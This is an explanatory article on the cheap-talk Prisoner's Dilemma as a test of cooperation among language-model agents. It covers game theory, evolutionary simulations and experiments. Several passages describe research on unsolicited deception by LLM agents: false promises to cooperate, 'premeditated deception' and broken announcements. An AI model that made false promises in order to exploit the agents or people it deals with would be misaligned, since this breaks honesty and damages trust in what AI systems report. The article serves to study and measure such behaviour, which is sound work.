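# The Prisoner's Dilemma with Cheap Talk as a Test of Cooperation among AI Agents

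## The game, the message stage and what is measured

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both act selfishly than if they both cooperate. Since the 1950s it has been the standard simple model of why cooperation is hard. In recent years, AI researchers have had AI agents play it, mostly large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and have often let the agents write to each other before they choose. The agents don't have to do what they write. The researchers then check whether the agents cooperate more when they can send messages, and whether they do what they said.

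According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, are usually credited with discovering the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In it, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for betraying the other.

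### One round

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. With the payoffs that many experiments use, a player earns:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. Any numbers will do as long as T > R > P > S.

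If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection earns more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. A player who wants points needs to know only her own payoffs and doesn't have to guess what the other will do. But the other player can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

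The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 also make R (3) larger than the average of T and S (2.5). This matters when the game is repeated, because if R were smaller than that average, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

### Repetition and larger groups

In a one-shot game the players meet once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. In a repeated game, or supergame, they play a series of rounds against the same partner. Their choices depend a good deal on what they know about when the game ends, because a player who knows a round is the last can't be rewarded or punished for it in later rounds.

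Experiments differ in how the game ends and what the agents know about it. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three language-model agents play ten rounds and know the number in advance. In other designs, each round is followed by another with a fixed continuation probability, δ, so the average supergame lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or four if δ is 0.75. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, also ran ten rounds, but told their agents only that the number was undetermined. The agents therefore didn't know which round would be the last and had no δ to use in their calculations.

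The dilemma also extends to groups. In a public goods game, each member decides how much to put into a shared pool, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, give each of five agents 5 tokens and multiply the pool by 1.5. A token in the pool is worth 1.50 to the group, but only 0.30 comes back to the agent who gave it. If all give everything, each ends with 7.50; if nobody gives, each keeps 5. The temptation to keep tokens varies between experiments. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), a token returns 0.50 to its owner and 5 to the group, so an agent loses less by giving and the group gains more.

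The Diner's Dilemma is the same problem with five diners who agree to split a restaurant bill. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, the expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment than the cheap one and adds 6 to the bill. Her share of that 6 is 1.20, so she gains 3.80 by ordering it, whatever the others order. If all five order it, each nets 2, compared with 3 if all order the cheap dish. The worst result is −1.80, for a diner who orders the cheap dish when the other four order the expensive one.

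In commons games, players take from a shared resource instead of giving, and these games fit the Prisoner's Dilemma less well. In the game used by Shi and colleagues, five fishers can each catch up to 5 fish from a lake, but if the total passes 15, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. If the other four have taken 12 between them, the fifth fisher gains by taking a third fish but loses everything by taking a fourth. Restraint at three fish each is therefore stable without any promise, while mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the older story of herdsmen on a shared pasture only a "mild" Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because the group does best when somebody uses the pasture. Results from commons games may therefore not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

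### The games set beside it

An agent that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be responding to the payoffs or to the message. It may also just favour whichever option comes first. Researchers try to tell these apart with games that look alike on the page and reward different behaviour. Lorè and colleagues use the same four numbers throughout and change only which outcome earns which:

| Game | Payoff order | R | T | P | S | Best reply |
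|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Always defect |
| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Do the opposite of the other |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do the same as the other |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Always cooperate |

Snowdrift is named after two drivers stuck behind a drift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck. The game keeps the temptation to defect but makes mutual defection the worst outcome, so it tests how agents settle who gives way. In Stag Hunt, two hunters need each other to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter gains nothing by letting down a partner who turns up. The only risk is that the partner won't, so a message has an obvious use as reassurance. Harmony has no conflict, so it serves as a check because defection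 there can't be explained by temptation.

Matching Pennies has no order of this kind, because one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, use it as their main setting. It suits a study of deception because a player can win by being believed when she lies. Suppose a player who wants a match has chosen A and writes that she chose B. An opponent who believes her will pick A to avoid a match, and she wins. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who cares only about points defects whether he believes the message or not, so a lie is less useful. Taylor and Bergen compare Matching Pennies with Stag Hunt and with a game they call Nihilism, in which every payoff is zero and a lie gains nothing.

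### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if it is free to send and receive, it binds nobody, and no third party can verify or enforce it. The message therefore does not change the payoffs. A player who promises to cooperate and then defects still gets a payoff of 5 if her partner believed her and cooperated.

In costly signalling, by contrast, the sender gives up some of its payoff to send a message. The receiver can learn about the sender from its willingness to do this when some kinds of sender can bear the loss more easily than others.

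A commitment can change the payoffs of the later choice. Suppose both players of the game above hand over a deposit of 3 points, which they lose if they defect. Defecting against a cooperator now gives 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector gives 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 for cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant choice, so the dilemma is gone. Cheap talk leaves the payoffs unchanged, so it can affect play only through what the players believe or care about.

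The literature uses some terms loosely enough to mislead readers. Taylor and Bergen speak of "signaling games" although sending a message does not itself change the payoffs, and Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement "commitment breaking" although nothing binds the agents to their announcements. Both study cheap talk. An announcement is a message that states which action the sender will take or has taken, and a promise is an announcement of cooperation.

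AI researchers want this design partly because much of the earlier evidence on deception by language models, as Taylor and Bergen complain, consisted of anecdotes or of experiments that told the model to deceive. In a game the payoffs are exact, so a researcher can work out who would gain from a false message. Language models can also write freely, whereas experiments with people have usually offered a list of messages to pick from. The log records both the message and the action, so nobody has to judge sincerity from tone, although it doesn't show why the two differ. Researchers also have a practical worry, because companies are beginning to deploy agents that tell one another what they are about to do.

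### Choices in the message stage

Two experiments can both test "cheap talk" and have little else in common.

Messages differ most visibly in length. The shortest is one word, "cooperate" or "defect". Lorè and colleagues allow one short sentence of about eight or nine words, and Taylor and Bergen allow free text. A longer message lets an agent argue or threaten, but then somebody has to decide which action, if any, it announces. Lorè and colleagues also instruct their agents not to disclose their choice of action in the message, so their experiment can show whether talk makes play more stable, but it can't measure whether agents do what they announced.

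Studies also differ in whether agents can see each other's messages before writing their own. Lorè and colleagues hold back the first message until both agents have written, so neither can reply to the other within the round. Shi and colleagues have their agents make announcements in a fixed sequence, and each agent sees the earlier ones. Because the last speaker has the most information, Shi and colleagues also vary the position of the one agent that runs a different model in mixed groups.

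Agents may exchange messages once, before the first choice, or in every round. If they talk in every round, an agent can compare what another agent said in the last round with what it did. Shi and colleagues make this part of their design by having every agent score the others from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness after each round and including the scores in its next prompt.

Studies also differ in whether the message comes before or after the sender's own choice. If it comes before, a broken announcement may just be a change of mind. Taylor and Bergen rule this out in their main condition: the model chooses, then writes, and only then does the other player move. In a variant, the other player has already moved, so the message can't influence anything and a lie is pointless. Shi and colleagues instead ask for a private plan first, then the announcement, then the action. In their terms, an agent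 that plans to defect, announces cooperation and defects has deceived with premeditation, while one that plans and announces cooperation and then defects has deviated on impulse. They concede that the plan is text the model generates and may not reflect the process that produces the action.

Finally, either the agent or the experimenter may write the message. Messages written by agents show what they choose to say, but make it hard to tell whether the message caused any cooperation that follows, because an agent already inclined to cooperate probably writes friendlier messages. Assigning the messages isolates the receiver's response to them. In one follow-up experiment, Lorè and colleagues insert either "I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round" or a sentence about seeking one's own highest score, and combine each with a record showing that the partner just cooperated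 or just defected.

The instructions in two studies might give agents the idea of lying, although neither set tells them to lie. Lorè and colleagues tell their agents that messages are tools of influence and that the counterpart may not follow through. Shi and colleagues ask separately what the agent will do and what it will announce.

### What researchers measure

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are Cooperate. It doesn't show how those choices are paired, so studies also need to report each player's payoff. Suppose the rate is 50%. If half the pairs cooperate together and half defect together, the average payoff is 2. If every pair consists of one cooperator and one defector, the average is 2.5, even though no pair has achieved mutual cooperation and one player in each pair has earned nothing.

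An announcement is broken when an agent's action differs from the one it announced, whatever the motive. Suppose both agents write "I will defect" in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and then cooperate. Each earns 3, and the rates of cooperation and broken announcements are both 100%. If both had defected as announced, their messages would have been honest, but the cooperation rate would have been zero and each would have earned 1. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of agents running on Meta's Llama model, which kept announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, the cooperative choice.

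Taylor and Bergen call a message deceptive only if it is false and would benefit its sender if the receiver believed it. A false threat to defect doesn't fit this definition, because a partner who believes it has no reason to cooperate. A false promise to cooperate does fit if the partner would cooperate in return, since the sender then gets 5 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The definition deliberately leaves out intention because researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to ascribe intentions to a language model.

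The switching rate applies only to repeated games. It is the number of times an agent changes its action from one round to the next, divided by the number of chances to do so, which is nine in a ten-round game. Agents that always defect or always cooperate score 0. An agent that alternates every round scores 1, although its next move is easy to predict. Lorè and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a measure of persistence and do not claim that it measures good play or predictability in general. An agent that cooperates at random with a fixed probability p switches, on average, in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is never more than half. A long-run rate above one half therefore means that the agent's choice depends on what came before.

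## What game theory predicts

Standard game theory predicts that talk changes nothing in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who care only about their own points. The prediction is less definite when the game repeats, and it also changes if a player minds breaking her word.

### One round

Suppose Ann and Ben play the game once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and can write to each other first. The argument starts with the choice to cooperate or defect and works back to the messages.

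1. When Ann chooses, both messages are in the past, and cheap talk has left her payoffs as they were.
2. The messages may have changed her guess about Ben. Say she now thinks he will cooperate with probability p. If she cooperates, she earns 3p on average. If she defects, she earns 5p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p, and that is more than zero whatever p is.
3. So Ann defects after every possible exchange of messages, and by the same sum so does Ben.
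4. Both can see this before they write, so neither expects a message to change what the other does.

Believing a promise to cooperate doesn't give a self-interested player a reason to cooperate. Defecting earns Ann 1 point more than cooperating if Ben defects and 2 points more if he cooperates, so with these payoffs a convincing promise from Ben makes defection more tempting. The same is true for Ben. If he understands this, he won't believe Ann's promise, and if he believes it but acts in his own interest, he defects anyway. He cooperates only if he believes it and ignores his own interest, and then Ann can exploit him. Promising "I'll cooperate if you do" doesn't help either, because neither player sees the other's action before choosing.

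In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and everyone ignores them. It is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing alone. If Ben ignores what Ann writes, she has no reason to write one thing rather than another, and if her words have no connection with what she will do, he is right to ignore them. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey of the theory, points out that this reasoning holds even when the players want exactly the same thing.

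Many games have both a babbling equilibrium and equilibria in which messages matter. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call it absurd to expect babbling where nobody has a reason to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, both players defect in every equilibrium, even though Ben understands Ann's promise.

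### Games in which a message can help

In Farrell and Rabin's example of useful talk, two colleagues want to eat together and have several restaurants to choose from. Susan tells Roberto, "I'm off to Eatery 2." He can apply two tests to decide whether to believe her.

A message is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to do what she announced whenever she expects the listener to believe it. Susan's message is self-committing because she wants to go to Eatery 2 if Roberto is going there. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Susan's message is also self-signalling, because sending Roberto to the wrong restaurant would leave her eating alone.

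The tests give different results for the games described earlier, with the payoffs that Lorè and colleagues used:

| Game | Message | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a restaurant | "I'm going to Eatery 2" | Yes | Yes |
| Stag Hunt | "I will cooperate" | Yes: keeping it earns 5, breaking it 3 | No: a defector also gains if the partner cooperates (3, not 1) |
| Snowdrift | "I will defect" | Yes: keeping it earns 5, breaking it 3 | No: a cooperator also gains if the partner gives way (3, not 1) |
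| Prisoner's Dilemma | "I will cooperate" | No: keeping it earns 3, breaking it 5 | No: a defector also gains if the partner cooperates (5, not 1) |

In Snowdrift, if only one player speaks, that might settle who shovels. If both speak, each has reason to announce that he won't, which leaves the question unsettled. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied a related game, the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. With talk, the players coordinated some of the time, but never fully if their interests conflicted even slightly.

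Stag Hunt is the game where theorists dispute whether a promise to cooperate is credible. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there, so a player who promises to cooperate and expects her partner to believe her has no reason to break the promise. Farrell considers that enough to make it credible. Robert Aumann disagreed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his version, two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. If they split up, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits because she doubts that Calliope will risk hunting stag. Artemis would still like Calliope to hunt stag, because that would give Artemis 8 instead of 7. She therefore says "I'll hunt stag" whether she plans to hunt stag or rabbits. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players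 will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters. Charness also quotes a remark by Farrell that seems to me useful for designing experiments. Farrell said that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses her move before her message, but much less clearly so if she chooses the message first.

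 Taylor and Bergen's main condition, in which the model chooses and then writes, is the order that favours Aumann.

Whether players cooperate also depends on how risky cooperation is. With Aumann's payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner will do the same with a probability of at least 7/8. In the Stag Hunt that Lorè and colleagues gave to language models, if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 5p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), so a probability of 1/3 is enough. A message doesn't need to be nearly as convincing in that game, so a result from one Stag Hunt may not apply to another.

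### Hidden facts and announced intentions

The best-known theorem about cheap talk, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), concerns a different situation from the Prisoner's Dilemma. A sender who knows a fact reports on it to a receiver who doesn't know it, and then only the receiver acts.

Suppose the fact is a number t, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to t, but the sender would like it to be t + 0.05, and each does worse the further the action is from that ideal. An exact report can't be credible, because the sender would add a little to it and the receiver would learn to subtract. But a vague report can be credible if the sender can say only "low" (below 0.13), "middle" (0.13 to 0.47) or "high" (above 0.47). The receiver then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is about 0.07, 0.30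 or 0.73. A sender who knows that t is 0.20 wants an action of 0.25. She truthfully says "middle", which gets her 0.30, because "high" would get her 0.73, much further from what she wants. If her bias were 0.25 or more, even a report with only two ranges wouldn't be credible, and only babbling would be left.

Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium messages in such a setting always divide the possible facts into ranges like these. Under further assumptions, messages are more informative when the two players' preferences are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

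In a Prisoner's Dilemma with known payoffs, bringing the players' interests closer does not make their promises more credible. Ann has no hidden fact to report. Her message is about her own next move, which she can still change after sending it, and both players act. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 brings their interests closer, but defection still dominates, so Ann still has no reason to keep a promise to cooperate.

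Ann has private information if Ben doesn't know what kind of player she is. Baliga and Morris (2002) give an example with two firms in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*. Investing costs a firm 90 and brings in 100 if both firms invest, but nothing otherwise. Firm 2 knows there is a 1/5 probability that firm 1's cost is 110 instead, in which case firm 1 will never invest. Without talk, firm 2's expected gain from investing is at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10, so neither firm invests.

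Suppose firm 1 can tell firm 2 whether its costs are high or low. If firm 2's investment lowers firm 1's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm 1 wants firm 2 not to invest, so it reports its costs truthfully. Both firms then invest whenever costs are low. If firm 2's investment instead raises firm 1's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm 1 claims low costs to encourage firm 2 to invest. Firm 2 therefore can't rely on the claim, and neither firm invests, even though investment has become more valuable to both.

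In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every player gains when the partner cooperates, so an agent that means to reciprocate and an agent that means to exploit will both claim to be reciprocators. Baliga and Morris prove that a listener with only two actions can learn nothing in equilibrium if every type of speaker wants the listener to take the same action. The partner therefore learns nothing from such a claim unless lying makes the speaker worse off.

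### When the game goes on

In a repeated game, a player can punish a broken promise. The simplest threat is the grim strategy, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects in every later round. Suppose both players use this strategy and the game continues after each round with probability δ.

- Cooperating throughout earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which is R/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, which is T + δP/(1 − δ).

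Cooperating is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. For payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, it is 7/20 = 0.35. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses the second set with δ = 0.8, well above the threshold.

S doesn't appear in the formula because a player who is sure that her partner is grim runs no risk of being the only cooperator. In practice she isn't sure. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75, her expected total for the whole supergame is:

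| Own strategy | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

The choice between grim and always defecting is a Stag Hunt, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. Grim has the higher expected payoff if the partner plays grim with a probability above 1/5. At the threshold of δ = 0.5, a player would have to be certain that her partner plays grim. Meeting the condition therefore shows only that cooperation is possible.

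Many equilibria exist besides these two. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, equilibrium theory rules out almost no observable behaviour. This makes the theory hard to test. Anwar and Georgalos argue that which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other, and a message can change those expectations and so affect the outcome.

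But Aumann's objection applies here too. A proposal that both play grim is self-committing but not self-signalling. A player who intends to defect from the start earns 8 if her partner accepts the proposal and 4 if he doesn't, so she wants him to accept it too. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that agree to cut output, but they doubt that such talk is therefore harmless, and note that antitrust law doesn't treat it as harmless either.

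Talk can also weaken the threat that sustains cooperation. Under the grim strategy, once somebody has defected, both players get 1 point a round when they could have 3. If they can still write to each other, one of them may propose cooperating again, and both gain by agreeing. But if Ann expects that conversation, she can defect now for 5 points and negotiate a return to cooperation afterwards, so the threat no longer deters her. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes this as a longstanding problem for the theory, since the punishments that support cooperation are often bad for both sides.

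One way out is a punishment that the punisher enjoys. Suppose that after Ann defects, she must cooperate for one round while Ben defects, and then both return to cooperation. With δ = 0.75:

- Ben expects 5 + 0.75 × 12 = 14 from carrying out the punishment and only 12 from waiving it, so he won't agree to forget the matter.
- Ann expects 0 + 0.75 × 12 = 9 from accepting it. Refusing for one round and accepting later gives her 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7.75, so she accepts.
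- Defecting in the first place would earn her 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 11.75, slightly less than the 12 from cooperating throughout.

The scheme works, but this one-round version needs δ to be at least 2/3, whereas grim needs only 0.5. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, give a general theorem on cooperation when punishments must not hurt both players, extending what van Damme had observed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that in almost any two-player game, sufficiently patient players have an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Anwar and Georgalos note that such equilibria exist for their payoffs too. Players can therefore still cooperate when renegotiation is possible, but it then matters whether they talk once at the start or before every round.

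### A known last round

All of this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know there are ten rounds, as in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, round 10 is in effect a one-shot game, so both defect in it, whatever they have said. Cooperating in round 9 therefore can't change what happens in round 10, so both defect in round 9 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Sending messages before each round doesn't help, because keeping or breaking a promise has no effect on later rounds. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that this backward induction can't begin if there is no last period.

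The argument is fragile because it requires each player to be confident that the other will follow it in every round. In a two-round game, suppose Ann thinks Ben will either cooperate first and then copy her, or always defect. If Ben copies her, cooperating and then defecting earns her 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. If he always defects, the totals are 1 and 2. Ann therefore does better on average by cooperating in the first round if she thinks the probability that Ben will copy her is above 1/3. A message that raises this probability can produce early cooperation between players who care only about points, but it can't produce cooperation in the last round.

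### A cost of breaking a promise

Suppose now that players care about more than points. Both have promised to cooperate, and a player who breaks that promise suffers a loss equivalent to c points. The loss might be guilt or, in a machine, a trained aversion to doing the opposite of what it announced. It works like the deposit described earlier, except that nobody collects it and it doesn't appear in the experimenter's table.

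After the promises, defecting is worth T − c against a cooperator and P − c against a defector. Cooperating is still worth R and S. So a player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if c is more than T − R, and with a defector if c is more than P − S. The gap T − R is what she gains by cheating, and P − S is what she saves by not being cheated alone. Which of the two is larger depends on the payoffs:

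| Payoffs | Small c | Middling c | Large c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Below 1: still a Prisoner's Dilemma | Between 1 and 2: Snowdrift | Above 2: cooperation dominates |
| 37, 30, 17, 0 | Below 7: still a Prisoner's Dilemma | Between 7 and 17: Stag Hunt | Above 17: cooperation dominates |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ann keeps her promise even if she expects Ben to break his, as long as breaking hers lowers her payoff by more than 2. With payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, her choice can depend on what she expects him to do. Suppose breaking her promise lowers her payoff by c = 10. If Ben cooperates, she gets 30 by cooperating and 27 by defecting, but if he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. She therefore cooperates if she thinks the probability that he will keep his promise is at least (17 − c)/10, which is 0.7 when c is 10 and 0.5 when c is 12. In this case, exchanging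 promises has to make cheating unpleasant and also persuade each player that the other finds it unpleasant.

Persuading a partner is hard because a player whose c is zero will make the same promise, and she earns 37 if her partner believes her. If players differ in c and can't see each other's, they can't tell from the promise alone which kind of partner they have.

Charness notes that in one model of a true Stag Hunt, even a tiny discomfort at sending a false signal leads the players to the better equilibrium. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's aversion to lying must exceed T − R before keeping a promise can be a best reply to a partner who keeps his. Experiments that *Signaling Games* cites suggest that some people are averse to lying.

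Farrell and Rabin mention that people playing for moderate stakes may instead like mutual cooperation and want to cooperate if the other player does. This preference also turns the game into a Stag Hunt, even if players don't mind breaking promises. The two motives lead to different behaviour when a player has promised to cooperate but expects her partner to defect. She will defect if she only likes mutual cooperation, but will cooperate and take the loss if her c is large enough.

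### What a finding that "talk works" puts in doubt

If agents cooperate more in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma because they can write to each other, at least one step of the proof fails for them. The usual explanation is that the payoffs leave something out, since the agents may also care about keeping their word or about their partner's result. If so, the stakes should matter. Multiplying the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by ten raises the loss from breaking a promise, c, needed to make cooperation dominant from 2 to 20, so an agent with a fixed c of 3 should stop keeping its promises. For a language model, the points are also only numbers in a prompt, and saying that it wants as many as possible assumes something about how it interprets its instructions.

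The agents may instead care only about points and fail to see that defection dominates. Cooperation would then show poor reasoning, as would defection in Harmony, where cooperating is always better. An agent might also treat a single round as the start of a longer relationship, out of habit.

The proof also holds Ben's choice fixed while Ann compares her options. This is reasonable for two strangers but less clearly so for two copies of one model that have read the same messages, since whatever leads one copy to cooperate will probably lead the other to cooperate too. Pairing different models partly tests whether this similarity affects the results.

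In a repeated game with no known end and δ above the threshold, the same finding need not cast doubt on any of these assumptions. Selfish players who reason perfectly may cooperate after talking and defect without it, because both are equilibria. Cooperation is much harder to explain this way in a round that everyone knows is the last.

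## Simulated evolution and reinforcement learning

The arguments so far assume players who can work out whether to believe a message. Researchers have also simulated agents that can't. These agents follow simple rules that change over time through selection or trial and error. In most of the models the signals mean nothing at the start, so the simulations can show whether a signal can come to mean "I will cooperate" and whether it keeps that meaning when agents gain by lying. A language model has already learned from human text what those words mean, so the simulations can't show how it will behave.

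### The secret handshake

In an evolutionary model, each agent inherits a strategy and plays the game, and agents with more points leave more copies. Occasionally a random mutation produces a new strategy. Cooperators seem unable to spread in a population that always defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a lone cooperator earns 0 from everyone while the defectors earn 1 from one another.

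Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, described a mutant that gets around this with a "secret handshake". It sends a free signal, cooperates with agents that send the same signal and defects against everyone else. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), this works only if the rest of the population either doesn't see the signal or doesn't benefit from seeing it.

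Suppose 100 agents each play every other agent once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Silent defectors send nothing and defect. Handshakers follow Robson's rule. Mimics send the signal and always defect. Each agent's total over its 99 games is:

| Population | Silent defector | Handshaker | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 silent defectors, 1 handshaker | 99 | 99 | – |
| 98 silent defectors, 2 handshakers | 99 | 101 | – |
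| 50 silent defectors, 50 handshakers | 99 | 197 | – |
| 99 handshakers, 1 mimic | – | 294 | 495 |
| 50 handshakers, 50 mimics | – | 147 | 299 |
| 1 handshaker, 99 mimics | – | 0 | 103 |
| 100 mimics | – | – | 99 |

A single handshaker has nobody to cooperate with, so it earns the same as the others and can multiply only by luck. Once there are two, each earns slightly more than a silent defector, and the advantage grows as they spread. Then a mimic appears. It earns more than a handshaker in any mixture, because it gets 5 points instead of 3 from each handshaker and 1 instead of 0 from each fellow mimic. Mimics multiply until the handshakers are gone, and everyone earns 99 points again.

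Robson concluded that in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma a population can reach the better outcome only temporarily. In a coordination game like the Stag Hunt described earlier, the better outcome can last, because a mimic who defects against a handshaker earns 3, while handshakers earn 5 from each other, so mimics don't spread. Robson even thought that his argument made cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. That fits the earlier comparison of grim with always defecting, which was also a Stag Hunt.

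### After the mimics

Mutants with a new handshake can invade a population of mimics. If everyone sends signal A and defects, a mutant can send signal B, cooperate with other senders of B and defect against the rest. Silence could also serve as the new signal, since nobody is using it any more.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied the resulting cycle with a signal that reduces its sender's payoff. As mutations become extremely rare, the population spends nearly all its time either cooperating or defecting until the next mutant appears. In the working paper, cooperation then occurs half the time on average. The version published in 2001 makes the weaker claim that it occurs "a positive fraction of the time".

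Simulations with more frequent mutations sometimes produced long periods of cooperation. Cooperation did better when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection and when defecting alone paid little extra. In some cases, though, raising the payoff for defecting alone increased cooperation, possibly because mimics then wipe out the old handshakers faster. As long as some old handshakers survive, mimics can exploit them and earn more than the first users of a new signal.

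*Communication and cooperation* (Miller, Butts and Rode, 2002) simulates a one-shot game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and free messages. The agents are small programs with a few internal states. Two agents exchange meaningless tokens until both have made a final choice, and an agent that never chooses loses 5 points. Every agent plays every other once per generation. Agents with higher scores then leave more copies, and each copy has a 50% chance of a random change.

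With 50 agents, four internal states and two tokens, agents defected without talking in most generations. Miller and colleagues counted an outbreak of cooperation whenever both players cooperated in at least 10% of the games. They saw 3.5 outbreaks per 1,000 generations, lasting 4.5 generations on average, so the population met that low threshold only 1.6% of the time. In a longer run, the gaps between outbreaks ranged from 2 to 1,537 generations, with a median of about 155. When the researchers switched selection off, leaving only random changes, cooperation fluctuated wildly without forming distinct outbreaks. This suggests that random changes alone don't explain the outbreaks.

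The most dangerous mimics in this model are the handshakers' own offspring. A handshaker's program ends with an instruction to cooperate, and one mutation can change that to "defect" while leaving the handshake intact. A mimic can therefore inherit even an elaborate handshake rather than having to evolve it separately.

### Do more signals help?

Miller and colleagues also varied the number of tokens from one to four and the number of internal states from three to twelve. Adding a token mainly made cooperation return more often. On average, it produced 1.7 more outbreaks per 1,000 generations but made each only about 0.15 generations longer. An extra state produced about one more outbreak and made each 0.3 generations longer. Even with twelve states and four tokens, the equation they fitted to their results predicts only about 112 generations in 1,000 above the 10% threshold.

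They suspect that more tokens and states make longer handshakes easier to build, and that longer handshakes are harder to copy because a random change is more likely to damage some part of the exchange. Several handshakes can also coexist, so one mimic can't exploit all of them. In *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) reached a compatible result analytically by calculating how much time a finite population spends in each state. They found that cooperative strategies benefit as the number of available signals rises.

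In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) allowed up to 100 signals. Each signal deducts between 0 and 0.5 points from its sender's payoff, so this isn't cheap talk, but the signals again have no fixed meaning. In each generation, the model pairs 1,800 agents at random for a single game with the usual payoffs. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma stayed well above zero, although agents defected more often than they cooperated. The most common outcome was usually a cooperator paired with a defector. Mutual cooperation was comparatively rare, so much of the cooperation came from agents whose partners were exploiting them.

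The same agents reached almost full cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where the population settled on a few cheap signals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dominant signals kept changing as agents learned over generations to exploit each one. In larger groups, too, signals work better when interests partly coincide. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2015) found in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* that signalling promoted collective action most when coordination mattered most.

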